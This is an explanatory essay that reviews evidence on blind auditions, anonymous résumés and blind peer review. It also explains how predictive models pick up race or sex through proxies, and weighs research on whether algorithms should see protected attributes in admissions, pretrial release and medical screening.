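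| Semifinal | 38.5% (65) | 56.8% (44) | 36.8% (68) | 29.5% (44) |
| Final | 23.5% (17) | 8.7% (23) | 0% (12) | 13.3% (15) |

Few musicians played under both conditions, so the comparison uses only a small part of the data. The row for finals depends on eight successes: four women behind a screen, and two women and two men without one.

After adjusting for the year, the instrument and other differences, Goldin and Rouse estimate that the screen raised women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points in these preliminaries (standard error 6.7) and by 33 points in finals (standard error 18.1), but lowered them by 23.5 points in semifinals (standard error 13.3). All three results are only marginally significant, so the evidence that the screen hurt women in semifinals is about as strong as the evidence that it helped them in the other rounds. Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries who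 could see the semifinalists deliberately sent more women to the final.

For the audition as a whole, a screen in every round raised a woman's relative chance of getting the job by about 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.3. Fewer than 3% of candidates win an audition, so 1 point would be a large effect, but the true effect could easily be zero. Goldin and Rouse also examined the membership lists of eleven orchestras, which recorded 1,128 new players between 1970 and 1996. The screen made a new player 7.5 points more likely to be a woman. The claim that blind auditions explain 30% of the rise in women among new players is based on this estimate, which isn't statistically significant either.

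Goldin and Rouse acknowledge the large standard errors and the contrary result in their abstract, and say that the weight of the evidence persuaded them. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman and other critics argued that such noisy data couldn't support the paper's best-known figures, that women's chances were 50% better in some preliminaries and several times better in finals. The critics are right about those figures. The estimates lean towards a benefit for women, but they don't establish its size or rule out that it was zero.

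*Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (2024), a French study by Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, suggests the effect of screens depends on the instrument. The researchers collected records of 12,521 performances at 13 orchestras between 2001 and 2021. They excluded first rounds, where juries quickly dismiss the weakest players, and any round that followed an unscreened one. They then picked one performance per musician at random, which left 1,339.

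Their estimates imply the following odds of getting through a round for a woman, as a multiple of a man's odds.

| Women's share of the instrument's players | With a screen | Without a screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Players of the sex that is rarer on an instrument do better than the other sex when they perform behind a screen. Parodi and colleagues think this is because they meet more obstacles, as a girl who takes up the trombone might, so the weaker ones are more likely to give up. Juries who can see the players instead favour the sex that usually plays the instrument. If blind results reflect quality, these juries are using sex as a proxy for quality but favouring the group that plays worse on average.

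The screen therefore helps women who play the trombone and men who play the flute. Its average effect on women could be close to zero even if it makes juries much fairer, and Goldin and Rouse's main estimates would not show this because they pool all the instruments. The difference between instruments is statistically significant at the 1% level. But the orchestras chose when to use a screen, so other differences in how they ran auditions may have contributed to the result.

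### Anonymous résumés in France

Hiding identities had the opposite of its intended effect in a French trial, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2011) evaluated for the public employment service in *Evaluation de l’impact du CV anonyme*. For randomly chosen vacancies, the service removed the name, sex, age, address and marital status from the résumés it sent to firms, and for the others it sent ordinary résumés. The sample contained 598 vacancies and 1,268 candidates. The minority candidates were immigrants, children of immigrants, and residents of deprived neighbourhoods.

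With ordinary résumés, the interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for everyone else. Anonymity widened the gap by 10.7 points, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six. Firms held as many interviews as before, so they were interviewing other people in place of minority candidates.

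The journal version, *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Resumes* (2015), gives two explanations. Participation was voluntary, so the firms that took part may already have been well disposed towards minority candidates. Anonymity also stopped recruiters from allowing for weaknesses in a minority candidate's résumé. A recruiter may forgive mistakes in French after seeing a foreign name, or blame weak qualifications on the candidate's neighbourhood after seeing an address in a poor area.

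The first explanation isn't enough by itself. If the volunteer firms had been fair-minded and ignored names and addresses, removing those details would have changed nothing. Since the gap widened, the firms must have been using this information in minority candidates' favour. Some may have been making allowances, and the faulty test in the example above shows why that can be reasonable. Others may have wanted a more diverse workforce.

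If recruiters were making allowances for minority candidates, anonymity should mainly hurt those whose résumés have obvious weaknesses. If firms had a general preference for minority candidates, anonymity should also hurt those with polished résumés. The motive also affects whether anonymity made firms' decisions worse. Recruiters who can no longer make justified allowances will reject good workers, but those who can no longer act on a general preference may choose just as well as before.

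Because firms chose to take part, the trial is good evidence against a voluntary scheme but weak evidence about a compulsory one. A compulsory rule would also cover firms that discriminate against minority candidates, and anonymity could help candidates there. Even among the volunteers, anonymity weakened the tendency of men to favour men, women to favour women and young people to favour young people when recruiting.

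### Blind peer review

In a hiring trial, researchers rarely learn how good the rejected candidates were. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided this problem by studying an academic conference, where later citations and publications give some idea of how good each submission was, including the rejected ones.

Researchers submitted 657 papers to the 2020 meeting of Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. The 245 reviewers read only a short description and a two-page summary of each paper, and scored it from 1 to 10. Uchida randomly chose which reviewers would see authors' names, then assigned each paper to two reviewers who saw them and two who didn't. The table shows how much lower the first group in each row scored than the second.

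| Groups compared | Gap with names | Gap without names |
|---|---|---|
| Students and more senior applicants | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Applicants from lower-ranked and top-20 institutions | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Female and male applicants | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Papers with female and male lead researchers | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The change is clearest in the gap between students and senior applicants, with a p-value of 0.07 after adjusting for Uchida's testing of four gaps. The evidence for institutions is weaker, and the changes by sex could easily be chance. Blinding seems to have removed a bonus for seniority, since senior applicants' average score fell from 6.26 to 5.92 while students' average was almost the same with names (5.73) and without (5.74).

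If the conference had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than similar senior applicants. With only the blind scores, the difference would have been 1 point. Blinding would hardly have changed the gap between institutions at the conference's actual acceptance rate of about 60%, but at a 30% rate it would have cut that gap from 17 points to 7.

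Five years later, Uchida checked how often each paper had been cited and whether it had been published. Blind scores predicted both about as well as the other scores. Uchida can rule out an average loss of more than about 5 citations per accepted paper from using blind scores. Five citations is only a tenth of a standard deviation, but the average submission had 26, so a modest loss in quality is still possible.

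To find out why names had mattered, Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference in 2024 and asked reviewers to predict each paper's citations and publication. The reviewers also rated how engaging the talk would be and how much the authors and the conference would benefit from it. Uchida used papers' blind scores to compare submissions with similar content, and adjusted for institution, sex and subfield. Students had scored 0.45 points lower when reviewers saw names.

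| Source of the gap | Effect on students' scores |
|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 |
| Real differences in later citations and publication | +0.08 |
| Mistaken beliefs about citations and publication | −0.13 |
| Other aims, mainly an engaging talk | −0.33 |
| Unexplained | +0.10 |

Reviewers expected students' papers to receive about 5 fewer citations than senior applicants' papers with similar content. The actual difference was about half a citation. But the estimates are noisy, and the part of the gap that Uchida attributes to mistaken beliefs isn't statistically significant.

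Uchida counts reviewers' wish for an engaging talk as a separate aim, but reviewers may have been wrong about who would give one. The experiment didn't check their predictions against the actual talks. Pleskac and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, found that authors' characteristics did not predict the quality of talks at another conference. If that was also true at Cosyne, mistaken beliefs explain more of the student gap than the table suggests.

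Hiding names barely reduced accuracy because reviewers could learn little from an institution's name that wasn't in the two-page summary. Papers from lower-ranked institutions received about 12 fewer citations than those from the top 20, but only about 2 fewer when Uchida compared papers with similar blind scores. Content also explains most of the gap in scores between institutions. The remaining difference of 0.19 points could reflect a preference for famous universities, but it isn't distinguishable from zero.

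Pleskac and colleagues compared blind and non-blind review for 530 submissions, and also found that the two kinds of ratings predicted publication about equally well. But their results by group were different. Reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors, as at Cosyne, but also those whose first author was a PhD student. They rated papers with Asian first authors lower than papers with white first authors. Male first authors had a slight advantage under both systems, and it was larger when names were hidden.

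Reviewers' inconsistency may matter more than whether they see names. In Pleskac and colleagues' study, only 40% of the top-rated papers were the same with names visible as with names hidden. At Cosyne, 70% of the papers accepted under one system would also have been accepted under the other, but because 60% of submissions were accepted, random selection would have produced a 60% overlap. Uchida attributes most of the disagreement between the systems to which reviewers each paper happened to get.

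### Could evaluators guess anyway?

Musicians and orchestra managers told Goldin and Rouse that juries can almost never recognise a player behind the screen, because candidates play set excerpts for only five or ten minutes, and that jurors who guess are usually wrong. But a juror who can't name the player might still guess their sex, and would be right about half the time by chance. Neither orchestra study tested whether jurors could do better than that, and Parodi and colleagues assume they can't.

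A résumé offers more clues, such as schools, past jobs and languages, and a language model might notice some that a busy recruiter would miss. Still, the French trial is indirect evidence that the recruiters couldn't guess reliably. If they could, they would have treated anonymous résumés much like ordinary ones, and the interview rates wouldn't have changed so much.

Uchida measured guessing by inviting blinded reviewers to name the authors. Most of the guesses were wrong, and leaving out reviews with a correct guess didn't change the results. Answering was optional, so the reviewers who guessed may not have been typical. The results were also similar for the 551 papers that reviewers couldn't have found online. As with the orchestras, though, a reviewer who can't name an author may still have some idea what sort of author it is. Some reviewers may have recognised work from a well-funded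 laboratory, which would help explain why the gap between institutions persisted in blind review.

### Choosing not to look

Some evaluators would rather not know a candidate's race or sex, even when knowing would help them choose fairly. In *Bias Is Not Color Blind*, Rabinovitch, Vu and Shalvi (2025) asked 3,621 people, including hiring professionals, to choose the best candidate for a job across three experiments. They told participants that the selection test favoured one sex or race and explained how to correct the scores, which required first revealing the candidates' sex or race.

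More than half of the managers chose not to look up candidates' sex. When the bias came from something impersonal, such as the time of day a candidate took the test, only 30% declined to look. People who avoided the information were more worried about how they would appear to others and to themselves. They had some reason to worry, because job seekers thought that a manager who looked up candidates' sex was more biased than one who looked up the time of the test (Amsterdam School of Economics).

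Participants in these experiments didn't need to guess the information, since they could have it whenever they wanted. The recruiters in the French trial seem to have behaved differently, using names and addresses to make allowances for applicants. One possible reason is that ordinary résumés show this information automatically, so a recruiter can make allowances for a foreign name without having to ask where anyone comes from.

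The experiments probably make correction look easier than it is. Managers rarely know how biased a test is, and may disagree about whether it is biased at all. Employers who adjust scores by race or sex may also break discrimination law, so some managers would have a good reason to avoid the information even if they didn't care how they looked.

In *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) note that few organisations have blinding policies and want more evaluators to avoid identifying information by choice. They tested ways to encourage this in a mock hiring task. Self-blinding is good advice when the rest of the file is a fair guide to ability. If the file contains a score that is known to be biased, someone has to correct it before the evaluator self-blinds.

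## How does an algorithm act on race or sex after the field is deleted?

Fitting a predictive model to past data puts extra weight on any feature that stands in for the deleted race or sex field. The model therefore infers race or sex as a side effect of the fitting, whereas a recruiter reading an anonymous résumé may not bother to guess.

Leaving protected attributes out of a model is called fairness through unawareness, but the other inputs can still reveal them. In 2008, Dino Pedreschi and colleagues showed that decision rules mined from data could discriminate without mentioning a protected group. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues instead proposed "fairness through awareness", which requires a model to treat people alike if they are alike in ways that matter for the task. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing error rates between groups, which requires knowing each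 person's group.

Sharma (2026), who works for the American lending company Upstart, writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders still commonly leave out protected attributes. Leaving them out is the obvious way to comply with a law that forbids lenders to base decisions on race or sex.

### How the other weights change

Suppose a model predicts an outcome *y*, such as a salary, from a feature *x*, such as education. The group label *g* is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and the true relationship is

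*y* = *b*·*x* + *c*·*g* + random error

If a developer deletes *g*, the regression finds the best straight line through *x* and *y* alone. The slope of that line is the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*. Substituting the true formula for *y* turns the covariance into *b*·Var(*x*) + *c*·Cov(*x*, *g*), so the weight on *x* becomes

*b* + *c*·Cov(*x*, *g*) / Var(*x*)

Suppose the weight *b* on *x* is 1, the weight *c* on the deleted field *g* is −2, the covariance of *x* and *g* is −0.25, and the variance of *x* is 1. Deleting *g* raises the weight on *x* from 1 to 1.5, even though nobody designed the model to find *g*. Collecting more data doesn't remove the extra weight. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) points out that it disappears only if *c* is zero or *x* is uncorrelated with *g*.

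If the group is half the population, these numbers imply that its members average one unit lower on *x*. A model that includes the label predicts outcomes 3 lower for them on average, 1 because of *x* and 2 because of the label. Without the label, the predicted gap is 1.5. *x* still accounts for 1, and the other 0.5 is a quarter of the label's penalty of 2. The share of the penalty that remains always equals the squared correlation between *x* and *g*. With several features, it equals the share of the variation in *g* that a regression on all of them can explain. In effect, the fitted model replaces the deleted label with the best estimate of it that a weighted sum of the other features can provide.

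Žliobaitė gives an invented example in which education acts as a proxy for immigrant status. Everyone earns 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, except that immigrants earn 500 less. Immigrants also tend to have less education. A regression that omits immigrant status recommends 602 plus 128 per year of education. A native with one year of education earns 1,100, but the model recommends 730. Of the 370 difference, 250 comes from spreading the immigrants' penalty over everyone, and 120 comes from the native's short schooling, which is more common among immigrants. An immigrant with ten years of education earns 1,500, but the model recommends 1,882.

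The effect of deleting a field therefore varies from one dataset to another. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports results from four public-policy settings. Deleting the protected attribute made the models somewhat fairer in two settings, though disparities remained, and had no effect in a third. In the fourth, on prisoners' mental health, deleting race made the models slightly less fair. One possible reason is that the same feature can mean different things in different groups, so a model can't use it correctly without the group label.

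### One strong proxy or many weak ones

Sometimes a single remaining field is almost enough to identify a person's race or sex. Researchers often test fairness methods on a set of American census records that lists each person's role in the household, and the entries "husband" and "wife" reveal sex. A developer can easily find and delete a field like that.

Removing proxies is much harder when no single feature reveals much. Suppose a file contains 25 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of 60% of men and 40% of women. Any one of them predicts a person's sex correctly 60% of the time, but guessing the sex that most of the 25 suggest is right 85% of the time. If a developer deletes six of them, the remaining 19 still give the right answer 81% of the time. With 99 such facts, the guess is right 98% of the time. Real features overlap and differ in strength, but a résumé or a browsing history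 can contain thousands of them.

Deleting a proxy such as the postcode from a regression also shifts the weights, just as deleting the group label does. A feature that correlates with the postcode, like the distance to work, takes over part of its weight. Each deletion also reduces accuracy, as *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) points out. The postcode, for example, may help predict the outcome for reasons unrelated to race.

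*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) uses causal diagrams to show that deleting a proxy is enough to remove its influence if the proxy doesn't affect any of the remaining features. Deleting an applicant's name would fail this test if the form also had an email address made from the name. Even a deletion that passes leaves any other proxies for the same group in place.

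Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much information about sex survives a thorough deletion. They converted the text of 1,112 applications to a public policy master's programme into embeddings, long lists of numbers that summarise a text's content. A simple model then used the embeddings to rank applicants by how likely they were to be men. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, it ranked the man higher 99.6% of the time. This measure, known as AUC, is 50% for guessing.

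Isley and colleagues then used language models to remove names, pronouns, titles, words such as "daughter" and "waitress", and the names of single-sex organisations. The AUC fell only to 81.2%, even though no obvious proxies were left.

### Real differences and recorded prejudice

The formula works the same way whatever makes *c* differ from zero, but the harm depends on the cause. Suppose young men have more car accidents than young women. An insurer that deletes sex from its model will put more weight on the type of car. This makes its predictions more accurate, but it hurts careful drivers, including women, who like the cars that young men drive. If *c* instead reflects the prejudice of the people whose past decisions produced the training data, the model reproduces their mistakes, and members of the group lose out even if they are as good as anyone else.

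The standard example of an algorithm copying prejudice is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. Dastin (2018) based *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* on interviews with five people familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team built 500 models for different jobs and places to score applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and took account of about 50,000 terms.

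By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had identified, but many weak proxies remained among the 50,000 terms, and the company couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't use those instead.

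Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The Amazon case is weaker evidence of copied prejudice than people usually assume. Isley and colleagues point out that a model could also penalise the word "women's" if the résumés left out something that mattered for the job and correlated with sex. The model would then be using sex as a proxy for the missing quality, even if Amazon's past decisions had been fair. Nobody outside the company has the data to tell which explanation is right.

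Isley and colleagues trained a model to predict admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, from embeddings of the applications. They assumed the officers' scores were fair. When they changed an application so that a man appeared to be a woman, its predicted score rose by 0.67 points on average. A model with more information about applicants' academic records showed almost no such effect, so the first model had probably used sex as a proxy for information that the embeddings missed.

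To imitate prejudice, they then raised men's scores and lowered women's before training the model, which had no field for sex. Its predictions reproduced about 91% of the difference they had added. When they raised men's scores by an average of 2.5 points and lowered women's by the same amount, a policy of admitting the top fifth by predicted score let in almost no women.

The formula also implies that proxies and prejudiced labels do the most damage together, because the surviving penalty is *c* multiplied by the squared correlation, and is zero if either of them is zero. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) report experiments on seven datasets that support this. They changed some favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones, strengthened or weakened the proxies, and tested the resulting models on unaltered data.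 The combination of proxies and altered outcomes could be far more harmful than having few members of the group in the training data. If that applies to Amazon, the shortage of women among past applicants is unlikely to explain the penalty by itself.

### Finding and weakening proxies

The simplest check is to train a second model to predict the group from all the other features, as Ceccon and colleagues do. This picks up combinations of weak proxies, but it doesn't show whether the original model uses them. A feature that reveals sex does no harm if the model gives it zero weight. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore searches trained models for proxy use and removes it. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson similarly search regressions for a component that both correlates closely with the protected attribute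 and influences the result.

An average measure such as a correlation can miss a proxy that reveals a lot about a few people. In one of Sharma's simulations, a fifth of people belonged to a group, but among the 1% with a rare trait, 92% did. The trait's correlation with group membership was only 0.19, and its AUC for predicting membership was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. A flexible model could still single out that 1% and treat them differently.

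Sharma's test looks instead for the value, or range of values, at which the group's share is highest. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches

*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

Here *π* is the group's share of everyone in the data, and *B*, the strength of evidence required, is how many times more common the value must be inside the group than outside it. If *B* is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would almost never detect a proxy for the smaller group.

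Lenders usually don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates make proxies look weaker than they are. In one of Sharma's examples, 95% of the people with a certain value belong to the group, but the estimates show only 86%. The test then misses that value unless the lender lowers the threshold to compensate.

Sharma alters a feature that fails instead of deleting it. A separate model, trained with the group label, uses a person's other features to calculate a correction to that feature, and the lender's model receives only the corrected value. In Californian data on who earns more than $50,000, education was a proxy for the census category "some other race", which covered about 12% of people but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education cut the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the correction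 lowered the 29% to 16% and avoided about three-quarters of the accuracy loss from deletion.

That result depends on a lenient standard, with *B* set at 3. With *B* at 19, as in the simulations, the threshold would have been about 72% and education would have passed. Sharma leaves the choice to the lender and says that regulators have given little concrete guidance. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could cap the proxy power they allow a variable and adjust the caps as courts and developers learn more. The test also examines one feature at a time, so 25 weak proxies could each pass and still together identify the group.

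Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test based on explanations of a model's predictions. For each prediction, Shapley values measure how much each feature raised or lowered the result. A second model, called an "inspector", then predicts the person's group from these contributions alone. If it does better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. The test can catch a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel out and average predictions look equal.

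But the inspector will also flag a model that uses a legitimate feature on which the groups differ. In the regression above, if *x* follows a bell curve within each group, the inspector's AUC is about 79% whether the weight on *x* is the inflated 1.5 or the correct 1. To find the extra 0.5, a developer has to fit the regression with and without the group label and compare the weights.

Developers can also choose which information a model receives, instead of trying to remove signs of group membership. Isley and colleagues listed 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations, and had language models rate each application on them. Models trained on these ratings barely responded to an applicant's apparent sex. They also selected more women and better-qualified classes than models trained on embeddings, however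 much prejudice the training scores contained. Prejudiced training scores could still distort the weight given to each measure, for example by giving too little credit for public service if women do more of it.

### Estimating with the label and predicting without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, keep the contested features but prevent them from acting as proxies for the group. The developer first fits the model with the group label included. In the regression above, this gives *x* its correct weight of 1 and the label its weight of −2. The developer then sets the label to the same value for everyone, such as the population average, when making predictions. Including the label during fitting keeps *x* from picking up the group's effect, and fixing the label's value during prediction keeps it from affecting anyone's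 position relative to others.

The table compares the options in the same example, assuming the group makes up half the population. The last column leaves out the random error, which no model can predict.

| Model | Predicted gap between groups | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses *x* and the label | 3 | 0 |
| Uses *x* only | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Fits with the label, predicts with it fixed | 1 | 1 |
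| Uses neither | 0 | 3 |

Deleting only the label gives a squared error of 0.75. The repair raises it to 1, because the model can no longer infer the group, and deleting both the label and *x* raises it to 3. Pope and Sydnor similarly find, using data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers, that their method removes the proxy effects and predicts better than a model that excludes the contested variables.

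The repair leaves a gap of 1 because the groups differ on *x*. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on why they differ, which the regression can't show.

How much the lost accuracy matters depends on what *c* measures. If the group really has worse outcomes, the repaired model's larger mistakes cost an insurer or lender money. If *c* is prejudice, the repair only makes the model worse at predicting prejudiced decisions. In Žliobaitė's salary example, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) against actual salaries is 231 when the developer deletes immigrant status and 250 after the repair. But if the right salary for everyone is what a native would earn, fixing the label at "native" gives the right salary for everyone, while the model that omits the label has a typical error of 268.

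In a regression like this one, the choice of fixed value changes the level of the predictions but not how people rank, so it matters when the predictions determine a salary, a price or who passes a cut-off. Žliobaitė suggests using the population average unless there is reason to think one group's past treatment was the correct one.

The method may be of limited use when the groups have very different values on the predictors, because the model has to extrapolate. Altenburger and Ho found this in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, which studied a proposal to use consumer data to target food-safety inspections. The proposal could disproportionately harm Asian establishments. If almost every Asian restaurant had reviews unlike those of any other restaurant, the data would contain little evidence of how a non-Asian restaurant with such reviews would do. A linear regression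 extends its line to cover such cases, but common machine-learning methods make the problem worse.

The repair can also remove useful information. Isley and colleagues tested a related method that averages the predictions for a male and a female version of each application. Their original model had slightly favoured women, apparently because sex was a proxy for qualifications that the embeddings missed. Averaging removed that advantage without adding the missing information, so the method admitted fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the model built on the 396 measures.

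All of this requires data on who belongs to which group, at least while the developer is building the model. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that European data-protection law restricts collecting this data and that many people prefer not to give it. Some developers therefore infer the group from proxies to check for discrimination, and if they infer it poorly, they may overestimate or underestimate the bias. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to collect and disclose the data, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

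## Are people better off when an algorithm can see the protected attribute?

An algorithm that can see race usually predicts somewhat better than one that can't, but better predictions don't help everyone. In the best-measured cases, seeing race helped a college admit a more diverse class, would have kept thousands of black defendants in jail, and made little difference to most patients.

### College admissions

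*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) compared algorithms that predict applicants' college grades with and without using race. Inside Higher Ed reports that the version using race admitted a more diverse class and fewer students who went on to earn low grades. The race-blind version did worse because the same test score can go with different college grades for black and white students.

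Suppose a strong test score adds 0.2 to college grades in group A and 0.1 in group B, while strong school grades add 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B. If four-fifths of students belong to A and the groups are otherwise alike, a blind model learns the weighted averages, 0.18 for the test and 0.12 for school grades. It therefore ranks B's strong testers above B's students with strong school grades, even though the strong testers would earn lower grades in college. A college that wanted more students from B could lower its cut-off for them, but it would still admit the strong testers first.

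Kleinberg and colleagues argue that fairness concerns should change the cut-offs but never the prediction. A college does best by ranking the applicants in each group as accurately as it can and admitting the top ones, however many it wants from each.

The argument assumes that the college is allowed to use race. A Supreme Court ruling in June 2023 mostly prohibits American colleges from doing so, and *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) notes that they now have to remove race from any part of the process that used it. The argument also assumes that college grades are the right thing to predict. Only people who went to college have college grades, so the model may be wrong about applicants who don't resemble them.

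### Release before trial

An algorithm that sees race would be worse for black defendants in New York City than one that doesn't. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) predicted who would miss a court date in 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving black or white men released before trial. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss one than white defendants with similar ages, charges and criminal histories, so an algorithm that sees race adds 3.5 points to every black defendant's predicted risk.

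The table shows what would happen if the city released the half of these defendants with the lowest predicted risk. The two middle columns follow from the number of men in each group.

| Algorithm | Black share of those released | Black defendants released | White defendants released | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 41.9% | 75.3% | 8.35% |
| Leaves race out | 69.5% | 45.8% | 63.1% | 8.38% |
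| Uses race in training only | 70.4% | 46.4% | 61.3% | 8.40% |

If the algorithm could see race, about 7,800 fewer black men and 7,800 more white men would go free, and only about 40 fewer defendants would miss court. That tradeoff is hard to justify under any view of fairness.

The third algorithm is essentially the repair from the previous section, which fits the model with the group label and then gives everyone the same value for it. Yang and Dobbie estimate that using it across the city would have released about 3,500 more black defendants over the period than using the blind version, with 76 more missed appearances. These differences shrink when the city releases more people. At a 90% release rate, black defendants make up 73.8% of those released under the algorithm that uses race and 74.3% under either of the other two.

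A blind algorithm can also treat a group unfairly. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied one trained without race for the same city and found that it recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than that for black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Even so, giving such an algorithm the protected attribute can make things worse.

Yang and Dobbie's data cover only men who were released. The men whom judges kept in jail might have behaved differently from them if released, and no algorithm trained on these data can learn how.

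### Screening for disease

The case for using race looks strongest in medicine, because a patient usually gains from an accurate risk estimate, whether it is high or low. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used a national health survey of about 18,000 American adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity.

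The race-blind model badly misjudged diabetes risk for some groups. About 2% of the Asian patients it put at a 1% risk had diabetes, while slightly less than 1.5% of the white patients it put at a 2% risk did. Adding family history, income, waist size and several other facts didn't remove the errors, but adding race largely did.

Coots and colleagues then put a dollar value on the better estimates. They set the cost of a screening at $100, including the patient's time, and the benefit of detecting a case at 70 times that. For a patient whose chance of having diabetes is *p*, screening is worth $100 × (70*p* − 1) on average, so the expected benefit exceeds the cost when *p* is above about 1.4%. The last column shows the average gain divided by the share of decisions that changed.

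| Group | Same decision with and without race | Average gain per person from using race | Gain per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 | about $50 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | about $23 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 | about $1 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 | about $1 |

The average gain across all patients is about $1.50. It is small because most people are far enough from the cut-off that a better estimate doesn't change the decision, and those near it have little to gain or lose. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a patient whose risk the blind model estimates at 1.9% when it is really 1.3%. That patient gets a needless screening, which by the formula above costs them a net $9. An Asian patient whose risk is 2% but is estimated at 1% misses a screening worth $40.

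Much more is at stake when there isn't enough care for everyone who would benefit. If the health system could screen only the riskiest half of Americans, the cut-off would be a risk of about 6%. If a patient with a 5% risk took the place of one with a 7% risk, the first would gain $250 and the second would lose $390. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then benefit racial minorities about ten times as much. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025), a later study of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, also found that race may matter more when care is rationed. But it assumed that the models with race were accurate, which favours them.

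### When fewer inputs do better

More information can make a model worse if the outcome in its training data is not the one that matters. Developers often can't measure the outcome they care about, so they train the model on a substitute. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024) describes research on this problem by Julian Nyarko and two Harvard colleagues, who criticise the "kitchen sink" approach of adding every available input on the theory that it can't hurt.

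The main example is a model that courts use to judge whether someone is a danger to the public. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the model learns from arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Suppose that police arrest 40% of offenders in one neighbourhood and 20% in another. Someone in the first has a 30% chance of committing a crime, and therefore a 12% chance of arrest. Someone in the second has a 50% chance of committing a crime but only a 10% chance of arrest. A model given each person's past behaviour and neighbourhood will rank the first person as the greater danger.

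If we remove the neighbourhood from the model, and people with each kind of past are split equally between the two places, the model has to use the average arrest rate of 30%. It then predicts a 9% chance of arrest for the first person and 15% for the second. This makes it worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. Including race would do the same harm as including the neighbourhood if police were more likely to arrest black people for the same behaviour.

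Nyarko and colleagues also tested this on a model that chooses patients for extra medical care. The model uses predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need, but white patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick black patients. A version with 128 inputs selected more high-need patients and more black patients than a version with 150.

This limits Kleinberg's argument that the prediction should always use race. The argument holds when the recorded outcome is the one the decision maker cares about, or is wrong by the same amount for everyone. But deleting inputs does not always help. If the heavily policed neighbourhood also had much more crime, a model that ignored neighbourhood could underestimate the danger there. A developer has to know something about how the recorded outcome is wrong before deciding what to delete.

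### Objections to using race

Critics of using race in medical models say it is a crude stand-in for unmeasured causes. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) supports them. It tested equations that predict lung function, using data from Britain (UK Biobank) and the United States (NHANES). The table shows how much adding race reduced the average error for black people as the equations included more facts about each person.

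| Facts already in the equation | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 47.4% | 29.5% |
| Also sitting height | 42.6% | 20.5% |
| Also waist circumference | 40.3% | 0.9% |
| Also immigration status | 24.8% | 10.7% |

Body shape and where people grew up accounted for much of what race seemed to contribute. But race still helped in the equations that included the most variables, and in the diabetes study, additional information did much less to replace it.

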